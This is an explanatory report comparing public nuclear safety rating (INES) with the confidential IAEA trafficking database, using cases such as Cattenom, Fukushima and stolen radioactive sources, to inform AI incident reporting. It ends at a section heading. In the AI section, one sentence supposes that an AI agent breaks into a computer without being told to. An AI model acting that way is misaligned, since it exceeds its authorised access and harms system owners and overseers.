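# Separate reporting systems for nuclear safety events and nuclear security incidents, and what they suggest for AI

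## The two nuclear reporting systems and the terms used to describe them

Governments share information about nuclear safety events and security incidents through two main international systems. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7, and countries use it to tell the public how significant an event was for safety. The Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) is a confidential record of nuclear and other radioactive material that has been stolen, smuggled, lost or found in the wrong place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, runs the database and helped create the scale.

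On 27 September 2026, staff at the Cattenom nuclear power plant in France, near the Luxembourg border, tested four safety valves on a reactor shut down for maintenance. The valves open automatically when pressure in a cooling circuit gets too high. On 29 September, the staff found that a calculation error in the tests had led them to set the valves to open a few tenths of a bar above the intended pressure. They corrected the setting immediately. The valves had worked throughout, but they might have opened slightly late in an emergency. The plant had also breached one of its standing operating requirements, so on 5 October it reported a Level 1 event on INES to the French nuclear safety regulator. Luxembourg's fire and rescue service informed the public on 7 October. Chronicle.lu's *Cattenom Records Level 1 Incident During Recent Maintenance* (2026) publicly describes the miscalculation.

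The Iraqi case involved a far more dangerous material, iridium-192, which pipeline inspectors use to look for flaws in metal. It was in a case the size of a laptop computer. If mishandled, a source of this class can kill a person who stays near it for hours or days. The US oilfield services company Weatherford told officials in Basra province on 15 November 2015 that the material had gone missing, according to The National's *Missing radioactive material in Iraq fuels fears*. Iraq informed the IAEA that same month. The news became public only in February 2016, after Reuters saw an environment ministry document about the theft (Stabroek News, *Radioactive material stolen in Iraq raises security concerns*, 2016). A ministry spokesman declined to discuss it, citing national security.

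### Safety and security

Nuclear safety and nuclear security differ, roughly, in whether somebody meant to do wrong. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their harm to people and the environment. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. In the IAEA (2022) glossary, a matter falls under security if it involves a "criminal or intentional unauthorized" act. A technician who miscalculates a valve setting has made a safety mistake, but setting the valve wrong on purpose creates a security problem, even though the physical danger is identical.

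Safety and security overlap, and the IAEA acknowledges that there is "not an exact distinction" between the terms. Strictly, safety covers harm from radiation whatever the cause, so sabotage that releases radiation falls under both. Access controls, emergency plans and searches for missing sources also serve both purposes. In practice, officials often don't know the intent when they have to decide whom to tell. Three months after the loss of the Basra source, a US official quoted by Daily Sabah (2016) still could not say whether it had been stolen or misplaced.

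The IAEA cannot compel a country to file a report under either system. Each member state decides "whether, when and how" to communicate an event's INES level, according to the IAEA's publication *The INES Scale*. States that join the ITDB are not obliged to report to it either, under the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023). Binding duties exist elsewhere, such as in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and a state that files an ITDB report must still meet them.

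### The scale and the database

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed INES in 1990 for nuclear power plants and later extended it to other civil uses of radiation. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is meant to represent events about ten times as severe as the level below, according to the IAEA leaflet *INES*. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl is rated Level 7.

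The IAEA set up the ITDB in 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. Officials in 145 participating states send in reports and can read those from other states.

INES is a scale for rating events, similar to the Richter scale for earthquakes, although people speak of events being "on" it as if it were a database. The reports are kept on a separate public website, the Nuclear Events Web-based System, which the IAEA's *About NEWS* describes as a repository of INES rating reports that countries file and update. The website is far from a full list of events, because the IAEA encourages states to post those at Level 2 and above, plus any that attract international interest, and the site shows only the past 12 months. The Cattenom valve error, at Level 1, fell below that threshold, and people in Luxembourg heard of it because local institutions chose to tell them.

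The ITDB covers more than the trafficking its name suggests. Trafficking was its subject in its first years, but in 2000 the participating states widened it to other unauthorised activities. It now covers all material outside regulatory control, meaning outside a state's licensing and oversight. This includes losses, abandoned sources that turn up in scrap metal, improper disposal by people who may not know they are doing anything wrong, and scams in which a swindler offers harmless material as uranium. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), participating states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, of which only 359 had a likely link to trafficking or malicious use. About 68% probably had no such link, and the intent was unclear for the remaining 24%.

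So the boundary between INES and the ITDB only loosely follows the boundary between safety and security. According to the IAEA leaflet, INES is not for rating "security-related events", yet the leaflet's table puts a lost or stolen highly radioactive source at Level 3. The two statements are compatible if the rating measures only the radiation danger and ignores any crime. One missing source can then properly appear in both systems, publicly in INES as a hazard and confidentially in the ITDB as a possible theft.

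### What reports are for

People report mishaps mainly to warn those at risk, learn from failure, hold operators to account, and help police or intelligence services. These aims conflict, mostly over who should see the report.

Warnings must quickly reach anyone who might get hurt. On 1 October 2026, thieves in greater São Paulo took a van carrying actinium-225, a radioactive substance for treating cancer. Two days later, Campos (2026) reported in *Material radioativo é roubado na Grande São Paulo e agência alerta população* that Brazil's nuclear safety authority had alerted the public while the material was still missing. The alerts told people not to open or handle the package. By 6 October the authorities had found it on a vacant lot, according to Petronotícias' *Material radioativo roubado quinta-feira passada em São Paulo finalmente foi encontrado*. The theft was a security event, but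 Brazil publicised it because the risk that a stranger would open the package was more pressing than anything the thieves might learn from the news.

The IAEA tells states not to base emergency decisions on INES, which they apply after the event, and its guidelines rule out using the ITDB as an alert system. For urgent messages between governments, the IAEA keeps a separate secure website that is available around the clock. States use it whether the cause is an accident, negligence or a deliberate act, so they can send a message before establishing intent.

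Learning from failure takes longer and depends on records of earlier events. In September 2025 a Cattenom worker who meant to work on reactor 4 closed a valve on reactor 3, which stopped the washing of a filter for almost four hours. The French utility EDF, which operates the plant, first declared this a Level 0 event, with no safety significance. A closer analysis then found causes in common with a similar mistake in 2022, and EDF accepted that its earlier remedies had not worked well enough. Without a record of the 2022 event, the new one would have looked like an isolated mistake. The ITDB allows the same kind of learning across borders. More than half of the thefts in it happened during transport (American Nuclear Society, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026), and the IAEA used that finding to press for better transport security. A country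 with only two or three recorded thefts would have had trouble seeing the pattern.

The closed valve also bears on accountability, because people outside a company can press it to correct a rating only if they can read about the event. EDF raised the event's rating to Level 1 after the regulator asked it to reconsider because the mistake had happened before, according to the Département de la Moselle (2026), the local authority for the area. A year later EDF raised another Cattenom rating from 0 to 1. In May 2026 a worker had found the inner door of an airlock a few centimetres open, and investigators concluded that it had probably been open since November 2024. The outer door had stayed locked, so nothing could leak, but readers of Chronicle.lu's *Cattenom Nuclear Plant Reclassifies Safety Event as Level 1 Incident* (2026) could see that a required door had been open for more than 17 months.

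The IAEA warns against using INES to compare operators or countries, partly because they differ in what they tell the public, which would make a frank operator look worse than a secretive one.

Police and intelligence services need details that the other readers mostly don't need. Officials with access to the ITDB can compare the markings on seized material, or photographs of it, with earlier reports from other countries. According to Gredinger and Kancsar in *Missing or Stolen?*, the shared information sometimes allows investigators to link cases. The international police organisation INTERPOL also has access to the database. Publicity can do damage because suspects can read the news too, so states may hold back the sensitive part of a report. They leave out personal information about suspects altogether.

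Warning and accountability therefore work better when many people read the reports, and criminal investigation works better when few do. Learning can work with a wide or narrow readership, because a closed group can learn a good deal from its own reports if it includes the people who can fix the problem.

### Three design questions

Anyone who sets up a reporting system has to decide what people must report, who may read the reports, and how soon the reports must arrive.

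What people must report depends partly on how serious an event has to be. The Cattenom valve error was a near miss, an event that did no harm but could have, and systems that ignore near misses lose most of their chances to learn without harm. INES can include near misses, and the ITDB can include foiled thefts and sales. Neither system makes reporting mandatory, though a country may commit itself to reporting or require its operators to report. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require the companies it licenses to use INES, but it has promised to send the IAEA a rating for any event at Level 2 or above, according to its *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (about emergency preparedness)*.

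A report can be public, meaning anyone may read it, or restricted, meaning only named authorities or members of a sharing group may read it. Most real systems mix the two. The ITDB usually gives participating states the full report, gives international organisations the basic facts without the narrative, and gives the public yearly totals. The IAEA allows at most five people per state direct access to the database, and they may share its contents with colleagues who have a need to know.

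Faster reporting makes reports less accurate. Cattenom's staff reported the error six days after finding it, by which time they could explain it. The IAEA asks states to report to the ITDB within 24 hours where possible, but acknowledges that they rarely manage this because officials need time to establish what happened. Both systems reduce the problem by letting states correct their reports. INES permits a provisional rating, and ITDB members can update an entry when, for example, a laboratory has identified the material or the police have recovered it.

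### The question for AI

Governments and AI developers now face the same three design questions. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which someone steals, attacks or misuses one. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. Does AI need a division like the nuclear one, with public reports of accidents and restricted reports of theft, misuse and attack? The parallel is imperfect. When an iridium source is stolen, its owner can see that it is missing and the police can recover it, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy. The nuclear definitions also rest on the assumption that only people act with intent. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks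 with little supervision, may break into a computer without being told to, and it is hard to say whether that is an accident or an attack.

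## A public scale for accidents, from Chernobyl in 1986 to Fukushima in 2011

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and power station workers were among the first people in Sweden to notice. Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, describe how, on 28 April, the morning shift at the Forsmark station found radioactivity on staff walking through a radiation monitor. The ground outside was also contaminated, and part of the site was evacuated. It soon became clear that radiation levels had risen all along Sweden's east coast.

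Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation. For six hours the Soviet authorities insisted that nothing had happened, according to Time. At nine that evening, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement acknowledging an accident and a damaged reactor. It omitted the time of the accident and the amount of radioactive material released, so other governments could not use it to decide whether to keep cows indoors or warn people about drinking milk.

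### A duty to tell other governments

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, IAEA member states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* at a special session in Vienna. It took effect on 27 October 1986, thirty days after the first three states agreed to be bound by it (IAEA, 1986).

The treaty's duties apply only to accidents that meet three conditions, according to the full text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The accident must involve a listed activity, such as running a reactor, storing waste, transporting nuclear fuel or using radioactive material in medicine. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The material must also have crossed a border, or be able to, in a way that could matter for radiation safety in another state.

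A state with such an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every country that may be physically affected, giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send whatever it knows that would help those countries protect people, including the cause, the make-up of the release, the weather forecast and any protective measures outside the site. The IAEA passes the notification on to other states, and each party keeps a contact point available at all times. If these rules had bound the Soviet government in April 1986, it would have had to tell Sweden about the release before the workers at Forsmark found it.

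The treaty lets the state where an accident happens judge whether a release could matter abroad, and sets no numerical threshold for that judgment. It requires notice "forthwith" but gives no limit in hours. Reporting other accidents is voluntary. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which melted part of a reactor core but released very little radioactive material, would probably not have triggered the duty to notify. The treaty's list of covered activities omits nuclear weapons. States that disagree about the treaty can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

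The treaty is also an arrangement between governments. A state may mark the details it sends as confidential, and the treaty does not require it to tell its own citizens anything.

### Restricted reports on faults

Nuclear specialists already shared reports of faults through a system that was closed to the public. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set up this Incident Reporting System (IRS) in 1978, and in 1983 the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power programmes, according to the NEA (2020). The two agencies still run it together. They renamed it the International Reporting System for Operating Experience in 2009 but kept the abbreviation.

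Each participating country appoints a coordinator, who decides which events would interest other countries. Reporting is voluntary. If the news is urgent, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month. The main report contains far more than an INES rating. It includes a narrative of the event, its direct and root causes, the safety assessment, what the plant changed afterwards and often photographs or diagrams. By 2020 the system held more than 4,300 reports. Only people who need to know the contents get a password.

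The NEA says that IRS reports are meant for technical experts and that restricting them encourages openness within the nuclear community. An operator may describe its mistakes more fully to other engineers than to journalists, and those engineers need the full description to avoid repeating the mistakes. Safety reporting is therefore partly restricted for reasons unrelated to theft or sabotage. One equipment failure can lead to both a short public notice with an INES rating and a long IRS report that the public never sees.

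The NEA and the IAEA publish general lessons from the reports every few years. Countries filed 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, and 153 of them involved human performance, such as maintenance workers not following procedures. Some events closely resembled ones from earlier years, which suggested to the NEA that plants had not always applied the earlier lessons, even with access to detailed reports.

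The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Countries filed 231 in 1985 and about 80 a year recently, but because they choose what to send, the fall could reflect fewer faults or less reporting. The system is still active. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025) describes a meeting in autumn 2025 where representatives of 23 countries reviewed recent events. The IAEA also runs similar restricted systems for research reactors and for plants that make or process nuclear fuel, according to its *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*.

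### A scale for everyone else

Neither the treaty nor the IRS helped the public judge how serious an event was. France and Japan already had national scales for this purpose. International experts began work on a common scale in 1989, so that a given number would mean the same thing in every country, and INES followed in 1990.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that 69 countries had adopted INES and the NEA credited it with fostering transparency. The NEA helped create the scale, so its praise is hardly independent. Still, the number of countries shows that governments found the scale useful enough to adopt voluntarily.

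### How officials rate an event

Officials using the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) first check that an event belongs on the scale. It must be civilian and matter for nuclear or radiation safety. The scale excludes an electric shock that kills a worker at a nuclear plant and a radiation overdose to a patient during treatment. It also excludes malicious acts, although it can cover the radiation danger from a stolen source.

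They then judge the event against three criteria: its effect on people and the environment, the damage to barriers and controls at the site, and the weakening of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards between a fault and an accident. They assign a level for each relevant criterion, and the highest level becomes the rating.

For smaller events, officials rate the effect on people and the environment by the radiation doses that people received. If one member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts, roughly four years of natural background radiation, the event is at least Level 2. If ten or more people receive that much, it is at least Level 3, and if a hundred or more do, it is at least Level 4. A single death from radiation also makes an event at least Level 4.

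Officials judge large releases by how much radioactive material escaped, not by doses, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even when a reactor has contaminated a whole region. They measure the material in terabecquerels. One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. But a terabecquerel of one substance can be far more harmful than a terabecquerel of another, so officials convert everything into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. They multiply the amount of each substance by a fixed factor and add up the results. The factor is 1 for iodine-131, 40 for caesium-137, 20 for strontium-90, 10,000 for plutonium-239 and zero for noble gases such as xenon.

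The criterion for barriers and controls applies only to large facilities such as power reactors, and covers serious damage that stays inside the site. If more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts, the event is Level 5, the highest level possible under this criterion, even if the building holds in all the radioactive material.

The defence-in-depth criterion covers events that did no harm but left fewer safeguards in place. Officials consider how bad the accident could have been and how many working safeguards remained. They can add one level if several safeguards failed from the same cause, if the procedures were inadequate or if the event exposed a poor safety culture. Even the worst near miss cannot rate above Level 3 on this criterion, and the limit is lower for small medical or industrial radioactive sources.

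Three Mile Island shows why officials need all three criteria. The manual has a worked example that closely matches it, in which more than 10% of the fuel melted but nobody outside the plant could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts. The effect on people and the environment was too small to count as an accident. Rated as a near miss, the event could have reached only Level 3. It is rated Level 5 because of the melted fuel.

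| Level | Name | Release to the air (terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent) | An event at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Explosion of a waste tank that releases 20,500 terabecquerels |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Three Mile Island, 1979, because of its melted fuel |
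| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | No release threshold | A near-accident with no safeguards left |
| 2 | Incident | No release threshold | One member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts |
| 1 | Anomaly | No release threshold | The Cattenom valve error, 2026 |

The boundaries at 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels are suggestions. The formal definitions use looser phrases, such as "several tens of thousands" for Level 7, because early estimates of a release are always rough.

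### Who decides and who hears about it

The country where the event happened rates it, not the IAEA or the committee of senior experts that advises the IAEA on the scale. Usually the plant's operator proposes a rating and the national regulator agrees or objects. According to the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), a country may let its INES national officer, the official who represents it in the system, settle any disagreement.

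The IAEA asks countries to send it a rating within 24 hours, if possible, for events at Level 2 or above and others of international interest. Countries can send a provisional rating and finalise it later, ideally within six months.

The national officer enters the rating on the restricted IAEA website that governments use for emergency messages, and the site copies it to the public Nuclear Events Web-based System. Anyone can sign up there for emails about new events, but only registered experts can open the technical documents. Within each country, regulators and operators publish events under national rules.

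### Fukushima's rating

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three of its reactors lost cooling, and their fuel melted. The country's nuclear regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the economy ministry (METI).

NISA rated each part of the damage separately. On 18 March it rated the accidents at reactors 1, 2 and 3 Level 5 each, the same as Three Mile Island, and the loss of cooling in reactor 4's fuel pool Level 3. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* counted eight separate ratings across Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, in the days after the tsunami. Readers who wanted to know how bad the whole disaster was had to combine these ratings themselves.

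On 12 April NISA replaced the three Level 5 ratings with a single provisional Level 7, because it now had an estimate of the total radioactive release. Reactor 4 stayed at Level 3. Japan told the IAEA before it told the public, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011).

The calculation takes two lines of arithmetic. According to METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), NISA estimated that the reactors had released 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 terabecquerels of caesium-137. With the caesium multiplied by its factor of 40, the total is:

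130,000 + (6,100 × 40) = 374,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent

NISA rounded this to 370,000, more than seven times the suggested Level 7 boundary of 50,000. A second government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, reached a higher figure. NISA had started from an analysis of conditions inside the reactors, whereas the commission worked backwards from radiation measured in the environment. It estimated 150,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 12,000 of caesium-137:

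150,000 + (12,000 × 40) = 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent

The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, but both are so far above the boundary that the difference could not affect the rating. Caesium makes up most of the total in both, although the reactors released far more iodine. NISA put Chernobyl's release at 5.2 million terabecquerels on the same basis, and so described Fukushima's as about a tenth of that.

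Later figures were higher. TEPCO, the plant's owner, estimates that it released about 500,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 10,000 each of caesium-137 and caesium-134 in March 2011 alone. Using the manual's conversion factors, that is equivalent to 930,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, which is closer to a sixth of Chernobyl's release than a tenth.

### What the delay cost

Japan could have rated the accident Level 7 sooner. On 22 March the French radiation protection institute IRSN estimated that 90,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 10,000 of caesium-137 had been released up to that day, figures that Greenpeace (2011) cited in a report on the accident. The INES manual counts each terabecquerel of caesium-137 as 40 of iodine-131, so the release was equivalent to 490,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, almost ten times the Level 7 boundary. Japan kept the official rating at Level 5 for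 another three weeks.

NISA's defence is that a regulator needs better grounds than a foreign institute's estimate, and it raised the rating once it had its own technical analysis. It had very little information in the first days because the plant's instruments had lost power. But for 25 days the public rating stood at Level 5, two levels too low, and the correction then looked like bad news about the reactors. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) had to explain that nothing at the plant had changed and that radiation around it was gradually falling. Headlines such as Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* compared the two accidents. The government's chief spokesman apologised to local residents, the Japanese people and the rest of the world.

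It is hard to tell how much the late rating itself damaged trust, because residents had plenty of other reasons to doubt officials' statements. The day before, on 11 April, the government had announced plans to evacuate more communities, some of them more than 20 kilometres from the plant. The best evidence is the IAEA's conclusion, in guidance it wrote after reviewing the accident, that raising a provisional rating damages trust and that frequent changes make the authorities look as if they do not understand the situation.

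The IAEA now advises countries to admit when a rating is uncertain. It notes that in the first days at Fukushima, the loss of cooling justified Level 3 on defence in depth alone, while the unknown release could have justified any rating up to Level 7. An honest rating would have been "at least Level 3", then "at least Level 5" once it was clear that fuel had melted. Stating a minimum prepares people for a higher rating later. The IAEA also advises adding together the releases from all the reactors on a site when one natural disaster damages several of them, as NISA eventually did.

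Officials are supposed to order evacuations based on conditions at the plant, the weather and measured radiation, so the late rating should not have delayed them.

### Criticisms of the scale

States rate their own accidents, and they have reasons to rate them low. NISA belonged to a ministry that also promoted nuclear power. The IAEA acknowledges that operators face a similar pressure to rate events low, especially where a company uses its INES ratings to measure performance. It also warns that a regulator may be tempted to rate an event too high. The IAEA defends national rating by arguing that the people closest to the plant know most about it, and it asks other countries not to offer opinions on a rating during an accident.

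That request is hard to reconcile with Fukushima, where the foreign estimate of the level was right and the official rating was wrong. A public method is a better protection against self-serving ratings. At the upper levels, a rating depends on a published formula and on radioactive material that other countries can measure. Outsiders can check much less at the lower levels, where a rating may depend on how many safeguards were still working inside a plant.

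The scale also stops at Level 7, so Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating. If the tenfold steps continued, Level 8 would start at around 500,000 terabecquerels and Level 9 at around 5 million. Chernobyl would then be at Level 9, and Fukushima at Level 7 or 8 depending on whose estimate one used. The IAEA replies that the Level 7 boundary is far below both accidents, and that the rating reflects how much material escaped, regardless of how wind, population or evacuation affected the eventual harm. This explains how such unequal accidents can share a level, but readers who saw "same as Chernobyl" in a headline could still think the two were equally severe.

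The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a replacement in 2011. He objected that INES has a few fixed steps with a ceiling, and that it mixes up the size of an accident with its effects. Seismologists keep these apart: an earthquake has one magnitude, but the intensity of the shaking differs from town to town. Smythe's magnitude depends only on the release to the air outside the site:

M = log₁₀(20 × R)

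where R is the release in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. A tenfold larger release adds exactly 1 to M, and there is no maximum. On NISA's figures, Fukushima has a magnitude of 6.9 and Chernobyl 8.0. The formula makes the difference between them visible, and it leaves officials less room for judgement once they have an estimate of R. But it has nothing to offer for an event without a release. The Cattenom valve error would have no magnitude at all, and neither would any other near miss. Since most events that regulators tell the public about are of that kind, Smythe's scale could supplement INES for the worst accidents but could not replace it.

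In a 2015 study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette compared the INES levels of nuclear accidents with their costs. They listed 174 accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each, including property damage, emergency response and clean-up. They found that INES levels matched the costs poorly. Fukushima would have needed a level of 10 or 11 to be consistent with the rest of the scale. INES was never meant to measure cost, which depends on land prices and on how thoroughly a government decides to clean up, but the result still matters to anyone who uses the INES level to judge how much an accident hurt a country.

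The three researchers had to build their own list because the IAEA publishes no complete history of INES ratings. Anyone who wants entries no longer on the public website needs permission from their country's national officer. Although INES was designed for the public, people therefore can't easily see whether serious events are becoming more or less common.

The IAEA's warning against comparing plants, companies or countries would apply to such a list too. The IAEA's manual gives several reasons. Minor events get uneven publicity, and two competent officials can disagree about whether a small fault is Level 0 or Level 1. Events at Level 2 and above get more consistent publicity, but they are so few, and their number varies so much from year to year, that a country with two may be no less safe than a country with none.

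## A confidential database for smuggled and missing material, from the 1990s to 2026

On 9 October 1992, Russian police arrested Leonid Smirnov by accident at the railway station in Podolsk, near Moscow. They suspected three friends who were with him of an unrelated crime. Smirnov was carrying about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in lead containers, according to PBS. He had stolen it from the Luch research institute, where he had worked for more than 25 years. He had read a newspaper article about how much uranium was worth and wanted a new stove and refrigerator.

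Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Smirnov's uranium was enriched to 90%, and he had taken it in small amounts over five months without Luch noticing.

His was the first known theft of weapons-grade material anywhere, and more followed as the nuclear institutes of the former Soviet Union ran short of money. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists ten cases of theft or smuggling of highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1992 and mid-1995. Most of the thieves were employees who acted alone and had little idea how to find a customer. In most cases, the would-be buyers were undercover police or intelligence agents.

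German agents offered smugglers $260 million for four kilograms of plutonium, enough for a crude bomb. On 10 August 1994, one of the smugglers flew from Moscow to Munich with 363 grams of plutonium in a briefcase, according to The Moscow Times' *Ministry Says Low Grade Nuclear Thefts Up*. Zaitseva (2010) writes in *Nuclear Trafficking* that many people thought such operations encouraged smuggling into Europe, and that Germany banned them soon afterwards.

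On 14 December 1994, after an anonymous tip, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of uranium enriched to 87.7% in a parked car in Prague. The smugglers had brought it in by train and spent about six months trying to sell it, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. In June 1995 the Czech authorities recovered two small samples. Investigators linked them to the Prague uranium and to a sample of less than a gram that German police had seized in Landshut a year earlier, a connection that neither country could have made from its own files.

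### How the database began

In March 1995, three months after the Prague seizure, the IAEA's governing board asked the agency to build a reliable database of trafficking incidents to help member states and better inform the public, according to the IAEA guidelines. On 3 August the agency invited governments to start reporting. Some sent in older cases, the earliest from 1992.

In 1996 the IAEA split its reporting form into two parts so governments could share the basic facts of a case and hold back the rest. For years the agency sent out the reports by fax, on paper and on CD-ROM. Since 2011 it has used a password-protected website. The system was called the Illicit Trafficking Database until 2012, when the participating states chose the present name to match its wider scope.

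### The route of a single report

Suppose a density gauge, which builders use to measure how tightly soil is packed, disappears from a truck with its small radioactive source inside. The firm that owns it tells the national regulator and perhaps the police. The regulator or police should then tell the country's point of contact, the official the government has appointed to deal with the ITDB. This first step can fail because police may be allowed to discuss a live investigation only with the courts.

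The point of contact compares the accounts, agrees with each agency on what the country can share, and gets permission to send it. The ITDB counts an incident as confirmed because a government has reported it this way. IAEA staff can send back questions, but they leave the investigation to the state. Since 2017 their software has copied each online report into the database exactly as the state wrote it.

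Part 1 of the form gives the date, the place, the type of incident, the material and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened, and may include the kind of thief involved and the progress of the police investigation. If the country restricts Part 2, other states and the IAEA's analysts can use only Part 1 until the country lifts the restriction. For minor incidents that happen often, such as the discovery of weak sources in scrap metal, states can send a short batch form every three months, but they cannot use it for thefts or for any nuclear material.

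The IAEA then alerts the points of contact in all participating states, who decide which officials at home need to know. Canada, for example, has two distribution lists. The larger one is mostly police, intelligence and border officers, and it gets only the cases that involve or might involve trafficking. The people on the smaller list read every report and look for lessons.

States and international organisations also get quarterly bulletins, and only states get a fuller analysis every two years. The public gets the totals in a factsheet early each year. The IAEA tells governments not to publish one another's reports without consent.

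### Three groups of incidents

For its first twenty years the database had no workable definition of trafficking. According to the IAEA guidelines, the participating states defined it in 2015 as deliberately moving or trading nuclear or other radioactive material without permission, especially when the purpose is or may be criminal. They also agreed to sort incidents by their link to trafficking or malicious use. Malicious use means using or trying to use the material to harm people, the economy or the environment. The table gives each group's total as Nuclear Engineering International reported it in 2026.

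| Group | Link to trafficking or malicious use | Typical incidents | Incidents, 1993–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | Smuggling, illegal sales, scams | 359 |
| II | Unclear | Missing material, when nobody can rule out theft | 1,120 |
| III | Absent or unlikely | Losses, wrong deliveries, sources in scrap metal | 3,147 |

A theft can belong in any of the groups, because the sorting depends on what the thief meant to do with the material. Someone who steals a source to sell its metal casing for scrap has committed a crime, but the theft goes in Group III if the state is satisfied that no trafficking was involved. The 3,147 incidents in Group III therefore include deliberate crimes as well as accidents. States have confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4% of thefts, according to Physics Today.

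Group I also contains different kinds of incident. Almost 86% are trafficking for profit, fewer than 2% are malicious use and the rest are scams, according to BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024). The group has about 350 incidents, so no more than seven were malicious uses in three decades.

In 2017, the IAEA applied the new groups to its older records. Casey points out in *Tracking and trafficking* that readers therefore cannot directly compare the group figures in recent factsheets with those in earlier ones.

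### What readers can learn from the totals

The IAEA released its latest figures in March 2026. Of the 4,626 incidents, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of those, or about 400, happened during authorised transport, according to the American Nuclear Society. In more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 240, nobody has recovered the material.

These totals are good evidence that the problem exists and is at least this large. Transport's share of thefts has risen to nearly 70% in the past decade, so it is a sensible place for governments to look. But the totals do not establish that a source is more likely to be stolen on the road than in a storeroom. That would require knowing how many sources are in each place and for how long. The IAEA estimates that carriers make 20 million shipments a year, while states have reported an average of about 12 transport thefts a year.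 The public also cannot tell how many of the thieves wanted the radioactive material rather than just the truck.

Changes from year to year are even harder to interpret. States reported 236 incidents in 2025 and 147 in 2024, a rise of 61%. The IAEA puts it down to retrospective reporting, which means that states sent in older incidents late. The running totals fit this explanation. The IAEA (2024) had counted 4,243 incidents by the end of 2023, and

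4,243 + 147 + 236 = 4,626

So each year's figure is the number of reports received that year, regardless of when the incidents took place. Officials with access to the database can search by incident date or report date, but the public cannot, and has to rely on the IAEA's statement that 2025 was not an unusually bad year.

A change in one country's reporting can also shift the world total. Recorded incidents jumped from 169 in 2005 to 259 in 2006 and 273 in 2007, then fell to 194 (Gredinger, 2024, *The Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*). The IAEA attributes the jump to one unnamed state changing its reporting practices. Better detection equipment can also raise the count. Zaitseva counted 64 cases caught by border controls in the 1990s and 454 in the following decade, when many countries were installing radiation detectors. Most of the new finds were contaminated scrap and stray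 sources that would previously have crossed the border unnoticed.

Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have had no incidents, failed to detect incidents, or chosen not to report them, and the totals don't show which.

Even the IAEA's written summaries can be hard to interpret without the cases behind them. In 2024 the agency called well-organised trafficking rare and added that "none have occurred for almost a decade", according to BusinessLIVE. Physics Today's account of the 2026 factsheet mentions a few better-organised incidents over the past decade. States may have reported new incidents in between, or the same cases may have fallen inside one period and outside the other. Outsiders have no way to tell, which matters a good deal to anyone judging the threat.

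Gredinger, who works on the database at the IAEA, ends her slides with G. M. Moore's remark that the database is valuable as a "weathervane" and not as a "scoreboard". The remark is fair for officials who can read the reports behind a trend and find out what caused it.

### The case for confidentiality

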